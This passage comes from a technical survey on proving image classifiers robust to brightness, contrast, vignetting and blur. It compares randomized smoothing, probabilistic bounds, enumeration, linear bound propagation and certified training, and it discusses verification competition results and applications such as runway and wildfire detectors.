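The competitors' figures need to be read with care. The last row covers a blur of 1 to 3, brightness within 0.1, contrast within 5% and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Li and colleagues had already certified 32.8% of ImageNet pictures against a wider range of the same four changes, using 100 times as many samples. The zero for Hao and colleagues on Gaussian blur recurs on CIFAR-10, where their own paper reports 67.4%. Different noise or blur ranges may explain the conflict, but the two papers don't contain enough information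 to settle it.

The figures for whole ranges may also be too high. Korzh and colleagues compute the share of pictures certified at each setting on a grid, then report the lowest share. If different pictures fail at different settings, the share certified at every setting is lower than the reported one. The overstatement is probably small, because pictures that fail at one extreme tend to be difficult at others too.

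The paper acknowledges that the bounds contain numerical error. It shows that $p$ and $g$ stabilize as the number of draws increases, and it suggests a standard inequality for estimating the remaining error. A strict certificate would have to subtract that error from the margin.

### Bounding the chance of failure

Some researchers bound the probability that a random setting changes the label, instead of requiring that no setting in the range change it. This assumes that settings occur at random. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) computes such a bound for the original network, with no voting. The method needs only the network's output probabilities, and the transformation need not compose.

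Let $d$ be half the gap between the two highest probabilities on the original picture, and let $Z$ be the largest change in any label's probability after a random alteration. The label can't change while $Z<d$. For any $t>0$,

$$\mathbb{P}(Z\ge d)\le e^{-td}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right].$$

For example, if the top two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, $d$ is 0.35, and the program bounds the chance that some probability moves by 0.35 or more. It tries 500 values of $t$ and keeps the smallest bound.

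The program estimates the expectation by averaging over 200 random alterations. An estimate below the true value would make the network look safer than it is, so the program repeats the calculation 30 times, takes the largest result and divides it by 0.9.

The safeguard relies on the assumption that $e^{tZ}$ has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. Under that assumption, the theorem bounds the chance of an underestimate below $3^{-30}$. If the standard deviation is ten times the mean, the bound rises to 55% (both figures calculated here).

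Rare failures violate the assumption. Suppose one setting in 10,000 flips the label and the others leave the probabilities unchanged. A sample of 6,000 draws misses every such setting 55% of the time, and the program then reports a chance of failure close to zero. Counting label changes does not require this assumption. If none of 6,000 draws changes the label, the chance of failure is below about 0.12% with 99.9% confidence.

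*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) uses the method to certify compressed networks. It describes the largest of the repeated estimates as conservative, but that estimate is conservative only if the assumption holds.

*PRoA* (2022) estimates the same kind of probability for colour shifts and other changes. It uses adaptive concentration, a technique that allows a program to check during sampling whether it has enough samples. *PRoA* argues that requiring zero failures may be too strict in practice. That is reasonable for a camera in changing daylight, as long as the random settings resemble the light the camera will meet. Testing with brightness changes drawn evenly from ±40% reveals little about how a classifier will perform at a tunnel entrance. The argument fails against an attacker, who needs only one setting that causes an error.

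### The number of samples per picture

According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), smoothing certificates typically require tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input. The number of copies varies more widely among the methods in this section.

| Method | Classifier runs per picture |
|---|---|
| Smoothing over strength, Li and colleagues | 100,000 |
| Small balls, Li and colleagues | up to 10,000 per sampled strength |
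| Small balls, the vignette above | 18,000 to 390,000 |
| Small balls, the defocus range above | 480,000 to 8 million |
| Two-layer gamma, Muravev and Petiushko | noisy copies × gamma draws |
| Combined changes, Korzh and colleagues | 1,000 |
| Chance of failure, Pautov and colleagues | 6,000 |

The lower figures for the vignette and defocus are this report's own calculations for unanimous votes, with 99.9% confidence across all the samples together. They use a shortcut from Li and colleagues, whose program stops sampling at a strength once its radius is clearly large enough, and stops testing the picture as soon as one strength fails. Even with this shortcut, their certificates took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet picture.

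The count of 1,000 comes partly from accepting a looser estimate of the votes. Even if every copy gets the right label, the lower bound on that label's share of the votes is about 99.2%, so Gaussian noise on an additive strength can certify a change of at most 2.4 standard deviations. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, that is enough to cover a brightness shift of 0.4.

A smoothed classifier also has to process many copies of each new picture to label it, even when no certificate is needed. The method of Pautov and colleagues avoids this because it uses the original network, which needs only one run per picture.

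## Verification without smoothing: enumeration, linear bounds and certified training

For brightness, testing the network on every shift by a whole grey level gives a much simpler proof than smoothing. The proof also applies to the original network, whereas smoothing proves something about a vote over random copies of a picture. A uniform shift of up to 40% in either direction produces at most 205 different 8-bit pictures, one for each shift from −102 to 102 levels. The program tests the pictures after clipping and rounding, so neither invalidates the proof.

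### Counting the possible pictures

VeriVis, a 2017 tool from the DeepXplore team, uses this idea. The strength of a change may be continuous, but rounding leaves finitely many pictures, so the tool has to find the strengths at which the picture changes.

A hard circular mask changes the picture only when its radius passes another pixel. The centre of a 224-by-224 picture lies between four pixels, so every pixel is 0.5, 1.5, … or 111.5 pixels from it horizontally, and likewise vertically. Swapping the two numbers gives the same distance, which leaves at most

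$$\frac{112\times113}{2}=6{,}328$$

distances and therefore at most 6,328 different non-empty masks.

Enumerating contrast changes requires checking more images than enumerating brightness shifts. A gain of $a$ turns grey level $v$ into $av$, rounded to the nearest integer, so the result changes whenever $av$ crosses a half-integer. For gains from 0.6 to 1.4, the 255 levels above black cross about 22,000 such boundaries before they clip. This count doesn't depend on image size, because all pixels at the same level change together.

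Blur and gradual vignettes lack that advantage. Two pixels at the same grey level have different neighbours and usually lie at different distances from the centre, so their rounded values change at different strengths of blur or vignetting. The table shows how quickly the counts grow (all calculated for this report).

| Change to a 224-by-224 colour picture | Pictures to check |
|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 205 |
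| Circular mask, known centre, any radius | at most 6,328 |
| Contrast, 0.6 to 1.4 | about 22,000 |
| Blur or vignette, if each value crosses ten boundaries | about 1.5 million |
| Circular mask, centre on any pixel of a 20-by-20 block | up to 3 million |
| Contrast 0.6 to 1.4, saved, then brightness ±40% | about 4.6 million |

The first three rows require fewer classifier runs than a smoothing certificate that uses 100,000. The last three require at least fifteen times as many as the certificate, and a third parameter would make the number impractically large.

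Enumeration does not make a classifier more robust. Under attack with brightness changes of up to 40%, the undefended ImageNet network of Li and colleagues kept the right label on only 18.4% of pictures, so checking every shift would probably certify no more than about a fifth. To certify more, an engineer would first have to train the network on brightened and darkened pictures. Checking every shift would then take 205 runs per picture.

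### Bounding all the pictures at once

When there are too many images to test individually, a verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every image in the set. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, starts with the lowest and highest value of each pixel and uses them to compute bounds for each neuron in turn.

Interval arithmetic does not track the fact that a brightness shift changes every pixel by the same amount. Take the row 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and a neuron that subtracts the first pixel from the second. A shift of up to 0.2 up or down moves both pixels equally, so the neuron's value stays at 0.6. Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of the two pixels, 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1, so it gives a range of 0.2 to 1 for the difference. Networks find edges by taking differences like this one, and the error grows from layer to layer.

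*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that represents camera movement by the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, probably in part because verifiers could prove nothing with wider intervals.

Linear bound propagation keeps the link between pixels. It treats the shift $b$ as the network's only input and bounds each neuron by linear functions of $b$. Before the first activation these functions are exact, so the two pixels above still cancel. Errors enter at the activations. A ReLU, the commonest kind, outputs $\max(0,z)$. If $z$ can range from a negative value $l$ to a positive value $u$, the verifier uses

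$$0\le\max(0,z)\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the upper line is at 0.5 when $z$ is 0, although the true output is 0. If the verifier splits the range of $b$ at the point where $z$ changes sign, the ReLU is linear on each part and the error disappears.

In *input splitting*, a verifier whose bounds are too loose to prove anything divides the input range and tries again on each part. Dividing a brightness range into a hundred parts creates a hundred small problems, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture would create $2^{3072}$. For independent pixel noise, verifiers therefore usually split the ranges of individual neurons instead, which is slower. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) gives this as one reason why brightness and contrast are normally easier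 to verify than pixel noise.

### An extra layer for brightness and uneven light

Verifiers accept networks, so the usual way to describe a photometric change to them is to place another layer in front of the classifier. For brightness, its single input is $b$, its weights are all 1, and its constants are the pixels of the picture. Clipping fits in as well, because

$$\min(1,\max(0,x+b))=1-\text{ReLU}\big(1-\text{ReLU}(x+b)\big).$$

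Semantify-NN, which Mohapatra and colleagues published in 2020, puts such layers in front of a network for changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. An existing verifier can then verify the combined network. Unlike the brightness guarantee from Li and colleagues, Semantify-NN's includes clipping.

Contrast and brightness together should be nearly as easy, since $ax+b$ is linear in both $a$ and $b$. Yet in the comparison by Li and colleagues, DeepG certified almost no images against the two combined. The likely cause is that DeepG's bounds became too loose as they passed through the network, because varying the contrast over a wide range changes the inputs to many neurons enough to switch them on or off.

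A further extension covers a change close to vignetting. In magnetic resonance imaging, a *bias field* is a smooth unevenness that makes one part of a scan brighter than another. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues, 2021) models this by multiplying the image by a smooth field with a few adjustable coefficients, and tests the method on both scans and ordinary photographs. Brückner and Lomuscio list bias fields among the changes that an added layer can express.

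A simple vignette is a bias field even when nobody knows where its centre is. If the centre lies at $(u_0,v_0)$ and the strength is $s$, the factor at position $(u,v)$ is

$$1-s\big((u-u_0)^2+(v-v_0)^2\big)=c_0+c_1u+c_2v+c_3(u^2+v^2),$$

with $c_1=2su_0$, $c_2=2sv_0$ and $c_3=-s$. Four numbers cover every centre and strength, and each enters linearly, so one layer with four inputs describes them all. An unknown centre, which ruins enumeration for the hard mask, costs little here. The price is that a verifier normally lets each coefficient vary independently. The set then includes fields that no such vignette produces, such as an even gradient from left to right, and the proof must cover those too.

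Gamma correction and the cosine-fourth law are not linear in their parameters, but both curve in only one direction. For a fixed pixel value $x$, $x^\gamma$ is convex in $\gamma$, so the straight line between its endpoints is a sound upper bound and any tangent is a sound lower bound. For $\gamma$ from 1 to 2, the upper line is too high by at most 0.032, or eight grey levels. Splitting the range into ten reduces this error to less than a fifth of a level (calculated here). The cosine-fourth factor is convex in $1/f^2$, so the same approach should work for a lens with an uncertain focal length.

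Geometric changes take more work to bound because a pixel's value can rise and fall several times as the camera turns. Durand and colleagues divide the range of angles into parts, fit a line to samples in each part, and then shift the lines until they provably bound the pixel's value. The program calculates the shift from a limit on how fast that value can change between samples. Their method ran up to 89% faster than the earlier one it builds on and gave bounds up to 7% tighter.

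### From pixel intervals to blur kernels

Proofs of robustness to blur took longer to arrive. DeepCert, a 2021 tool, encoded contrast, haze and blur, but according to Brückner and Lomuscio, its developers proved robustness only for haze and tested contrast and blur by experiment.

In 2022 Mziou-Sallami and Adjed proposed a bound that covers all blur kernels of a given size. A blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so it can't be darker than the darkest pixel there or lighter than the lightest. The method assigns each pixel this range and passes the ranges to an ordinary verifier. A successful proof covers every kernel of that size with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

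The row of five pixels shows how loose these intervals are. With a three-pixel kernel, every pixel may lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The set therefore contains the row itself, its reverse, uniform grey and every other pattern in that range. Each limit is attainable on its own, but not every combination of values can come from a single kernel. The intervals in effect give every pixel its own kernel, as in the unrestrained blur attack of Guo and colleagues. Even for the smallest kernels, 3 by 3 pixels, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed could verify at most 30% of pictures on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and in the worst case none.

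Brückner and Lomuscio give up that generality and verify one kind of blur at a time. They start with a target kernel $P$, for instance a diagonal streak of three equal weights, and the identity kernel $I$, which leaves the picture alone. A strength $z$ between 0 and 1 moves from one to the other:

$$K(z)=(1-z)\,I+z\,P.$$

Every entry of $K(z)$ is linear in $z$. For a three-pixel streak, the centre weight falls from 1 to ⅓ as $1-\tfrac23z$, and the other two rise as $\tfrac13z$. Convolution is linear too, so

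$$x*K(z)=x+z\,(x*P-x).$$

The program computes the two fixed images $x$ and $x*P-x$ once, using any machine-learning library's convolution routine, and stores them as the constants and weights of a new first layer. The network's only input is then $z$.

In the striped row, a horizontal three-pixel streak changes the second pixel from 0.8 to 0.4 and the third from 0.2 to 0.6. Their sum is 1 at every strength, and the linear layer preserves this relationship. Separate intervals for the two pixels would allow sums from 0.6 to 1.4.

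### What the kernel method proved

Brückner and Lomuscio tested box blur, sharpening and motion blur at four angles, using the verifier Venus with input splitting. Their largest network was a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of 50 correctly classified pictures they proved safe at every strength from zero to the stated limit.

| Kernel width | Largest $z$ | Box blur | Sharpening | Motion, 0° | Motion, 45° | Motion, 90° |
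|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 35 | 46 | 40 | 38 | 43 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 22 | 43 | 30 | 26 | 34 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 37 | 43 | 34 | 35 | 40 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

None of these runs timed out. For every picture that Venus did not prove safe, it found a strength at which the network gave the wrong label, so the counts are exact. The runs took between 75 and 300 seconds per picture.

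The two authors reimplemented the older intervals but could prove nothing with them on any network they tried, even for 3-by-3 kernels. Venus found misclassified examples within the intervals for nearly every picture. Most of these examples probably correspond to no single kernel, so they don't show that the networks fail under blur.

Kernel size and strength affected the outcome much more than network size did. Sharpening did little harm, which makes sense because it emphasizes edges, while blur destroys them. Ten of the 50 pictures survived a 9-by-9 box blur at full strength, which is perhaps surprising because the box spans more than a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture.

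On small fully connected networks for handwritten digits, the number of safe cases depended heavily on the direction of motion blur. With nine-pixel streaks at full strength, 36 of 45 cases were safe at 90°, 26 at 0°, 16 at 45° and 13 at 135°. Vertical motion smears an upright stroke along its own length, which may explain the gap. A random test of camera shake would average over directions and hide these differences.

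### What the strength parameter means

The strength $z$ in $K(z)$ controls a cross-fade between the sharp picture and the blurred one. At $z=0.6$, the network receives a mixture of 40% sharp picture and 60% blurred picture. A real camera that shakes less produces a shorter streak instead, without a sharp picture on top. In the table, the 9-by-9 box at $z=0.6$ left 37 pictures safe and the 5-by-5 box only 35, even though the larger kernel blurs more heavily. The larger kernel spreads its part of the mixture so thinly that the sharp picture remaining in the mixture may be easier to make out.

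So the nine-pixel result does not cover a streak of six pixels. For horizontal and vertical motion, a small change in the method would cover it exactly. Let $K_L$ be a centred streak of length $L$ that gives partial weight to the pixels it only partly covers. For lengths between 3 and 5,

$$K_L=(1-t)\,K_3+t\,K_5,\qquad t=\frac{5(L-3)}{2L},$$

because the inner weights become $1/L$ and the two end weights $(L-3)/(2L)$, just as they should (calculated here). The verifier can therefore start from $K_3$ instead of the identity and move to $K_5$. Four such steps, from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 7 to 9, cover every length up to nine pixels. Two-dimensional kernels such as boxes and defocus discs do not move in straight lines as they grow, so they would need an added allowance for the curve.

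The method has no need of a composition rule, because the verifier only ever blurs the picture once.

### Blur with pixel noise on top

Rounding a blurred image to 8 bits changes each pixel by at most $1/510$, which a verifier treats as a second perturbation, independent of the blur. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriDou, a tool that verifies networks against a spatially correlated distortion such as blur combined with independent noise. VeriDou also allows more general kernels than a fixed list of blurs.

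The added freedom greatly reduces the number of cases that can be proved safe. The supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* compares motion blurs at different angles. Between 156 and 185 cases were provably safe with blur alone, but only 53 to 126 with the dual perturbations. The supplement attributes the higher counts to the limited expressiveness of the restricted blurs, which miss possible failures. That is true if the noise can occur in practice. For a camera whose only fault is shake, the blur-only certificate is the relevant one, and its higher count is not an overstatement.

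The supplement also reports that results are stable across angles, and concludes that robustness does not depend on particular geometric properties. This does not hold in general, because results for Brückner and Lomuscio's digit networks varied with angle. Their ResNet18 varied less, so the effect of angle may depend on the images and the type of network.

### Training a network to be provable

Verification leaves a network unchanged, while *certified training* changes it so that proofs succeed more often. At each step, the training program computes bounds on the outputs over the whole set of altered pictures, finds the worst scores those bounds allow, and adjusts the weights to improve them. This trains the network both to give the right answer and to keep the bounds tight. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the worst picture that a search has found, so the network may still fail on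 worse pictures that the search missed.

Researchers have developed verification without smoothing mostly for pixel noise. A typical paper, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), uses a seven-layer convolutional network, images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and noise limits of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The competition report by Ladner and colleagues gives recent results for networks of the same kind.

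| Data and noise limit | Network | Clean accuracy, % | Certified, % | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |

The wide network at 2/255 looks less robust than the narrower one, but the unresolved pictures could reverse that ranking. Its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the narrower network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. At 8/255 the network mislabels more than 40% of clean pictures, which is a high error rate for a noise limit of eight grey levels.

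*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) extends certified training to blur because slight blur can cause failures in critical applications. Its main example is blur from a shaking camera.

The linear kernel suggests why this should be feasible and where plain intervals would fail. In the striped row, a three-pixel streak moves the second pixel by 0.4, from 0.8 to 0.4. Treated as an independent interval, that is ±51/255, more than six times the larger CIFAR-10 noise limit. Cutting the range of $z$ into 50 parts reduces the movement within each part to about ±1/255, which certified training already handles. To avoid making training 50 times as long, the program could draw one part at random for each picture at each step. It could also merge the blur layer with the network's first convolution before computing any intervals. Both are linear, so the merged layer would preserve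 the way neighbouring pixels change together. This is the present report's own sketch, based on the formula of Brückner and Lomuscio, and not the method of the 2026 paper.

A network trained this way would probably lose less clean accuracy than the ones in the table, because blur with one parameter can produce far fewer versions of an image than pixel noise can. It would have no particular protection against noise or kinds of blur left out of its training.

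### Aircraft and fire detectors

Most of the work on industrial systems concerns small networks with one narrow task. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues verified a classifier that Airbus was developing for aircraft on the ground. They considered noise, brightness, contrast and some combinations of these, and found the network considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. They saved time by reusing earlier results, since a proof for one range of brightness also covers every range inside it, and a failure in one range is also a failure in every range that contains it.

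Durand and colleagues applied their bounds for camera movement to a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible. They found practical weaknesses in that classifier and in networks from the verification competition. Their proofs assume a flat scene, which suits runways and road signs.

*veriFIRE* (2026) deals with blur in a wildfire detector. The sensor's manufacturer supplied an exact formula for how the optics spread a small hot target, but the formula is nonlinear and the verifier couldn't process it. The team therefore trained a small network to approximate it. This network takes four numbers (the target's horizontal offset, vertical offset and intensity, and the spread of the blur) and outputs a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. A further step inserts the patch into an unchanged background before the detector runs. The verifier treats the small network, the insertion step and the detector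 as one network with four inputs.

As with the imitated blurs of Hao and colleagues, the proof covers only the imitation. The team checked that the imitation's errors on training and validation examples stay below the sensor's noise floor, which is good evidence but does not bound the error at every setting. Such a bound would be much easier to get here than for whole photographs, because the imitation has only four inputs and 25 outputs. Measuring the error on a fine grid of inputs, and proving a limit on how fast it changes between grid points, could bound the largest error. The verifier could then let each of the 25 pixels vary by that amount.

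### How large a network can be

At the 2026 competition, eleven teams entered 13 verification tools. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting on a graphics processor, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
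| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Generated road pictures | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 95.2% |
| Indoor scenes, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets, pixel noise | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% |

In the second row, one network generates a road scene containing a vehicle from five numbers, and a second network estimates the distance to the vehicle. Some of these models are nearly 20 times as large as the CIFAR-100 networks, yet the tools settled more of the cases. This fits Brückner and Lomuscio's findings for blur and is encouraging for brightness and vignetting, which also need only a few inputs. The comparison is rough because the organizers of each benchmark chose their own ranges and time limits. The CIFAR-100 set also excludes images that a basic method could already verify, and the camera movements in the third row are the tiny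 ones described above.

A separate benchmark contains 60 cases from certified training, chosen to include many that a leading verifier had failed to settle. The best tool settled 38 of the 60.

The competition also includes VGG-16 at full ImageNet size, which has 138 million parameters. Its test cases change anywhere from one to all 150,528 pixel values. A brightness layer would reduce those inputs to one, but the verifier would still have to bound every activation in the network. The competition's vision transformers are further from the size of models used in practice. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas the image encoder of a large CLIP model has about 300 million.

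Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so network size doesn't limit it. Li and colleagues certified Gaussian blur for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, while the kernel proofs have only reached ResNet18 on 32-by-32-pixel images. Enumeration is also a black-box method and scales just as well, so network size is no reason to prefer smoothing for plain brightness shifts.

### How certain the proofs are

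The usual argument for deterministic verification is that its guarantees are certain. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certifiably robust networks, criticizes randomized smoothing because its guarantees are only probabilistic. In *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and Zhao (2023) consider probabilistic guarantees inadequate where safety is critical, because some certificates will be false.

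The objection is correct but weaker than it sounds. At the usual 99.9% confidence, up to one attempt in a thousand may yield a false certificate. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering that limit to one in a billion reduces the largest certifiable change only from 3.8 to 3.5 standard deviations of the noise (calculated here).

Deterministic proofs have a different weakness, which is that the software producing them can make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, the organizers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from fourth-placed NeuralSAT, 58 from another tool and one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but the network runs in finite precision, so an image very close to the boundary between two labels can get different labels on different machines. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is for tools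 to support every "safe" verdict with a proof that a separate program could check.

For someone choosing a method, the more important difference is which classifier the certificate covers. Enumeration and bound propagation certify the deployed network itself, run once per picture. When a proof fails, they can often supply a picture that the network misclassifies, which a developer can add to the training set. A smoothing certificate holds only if the deployed system also takes the vote, and when the votes are too close, smoothing doesn't show whether any harmful change exists.
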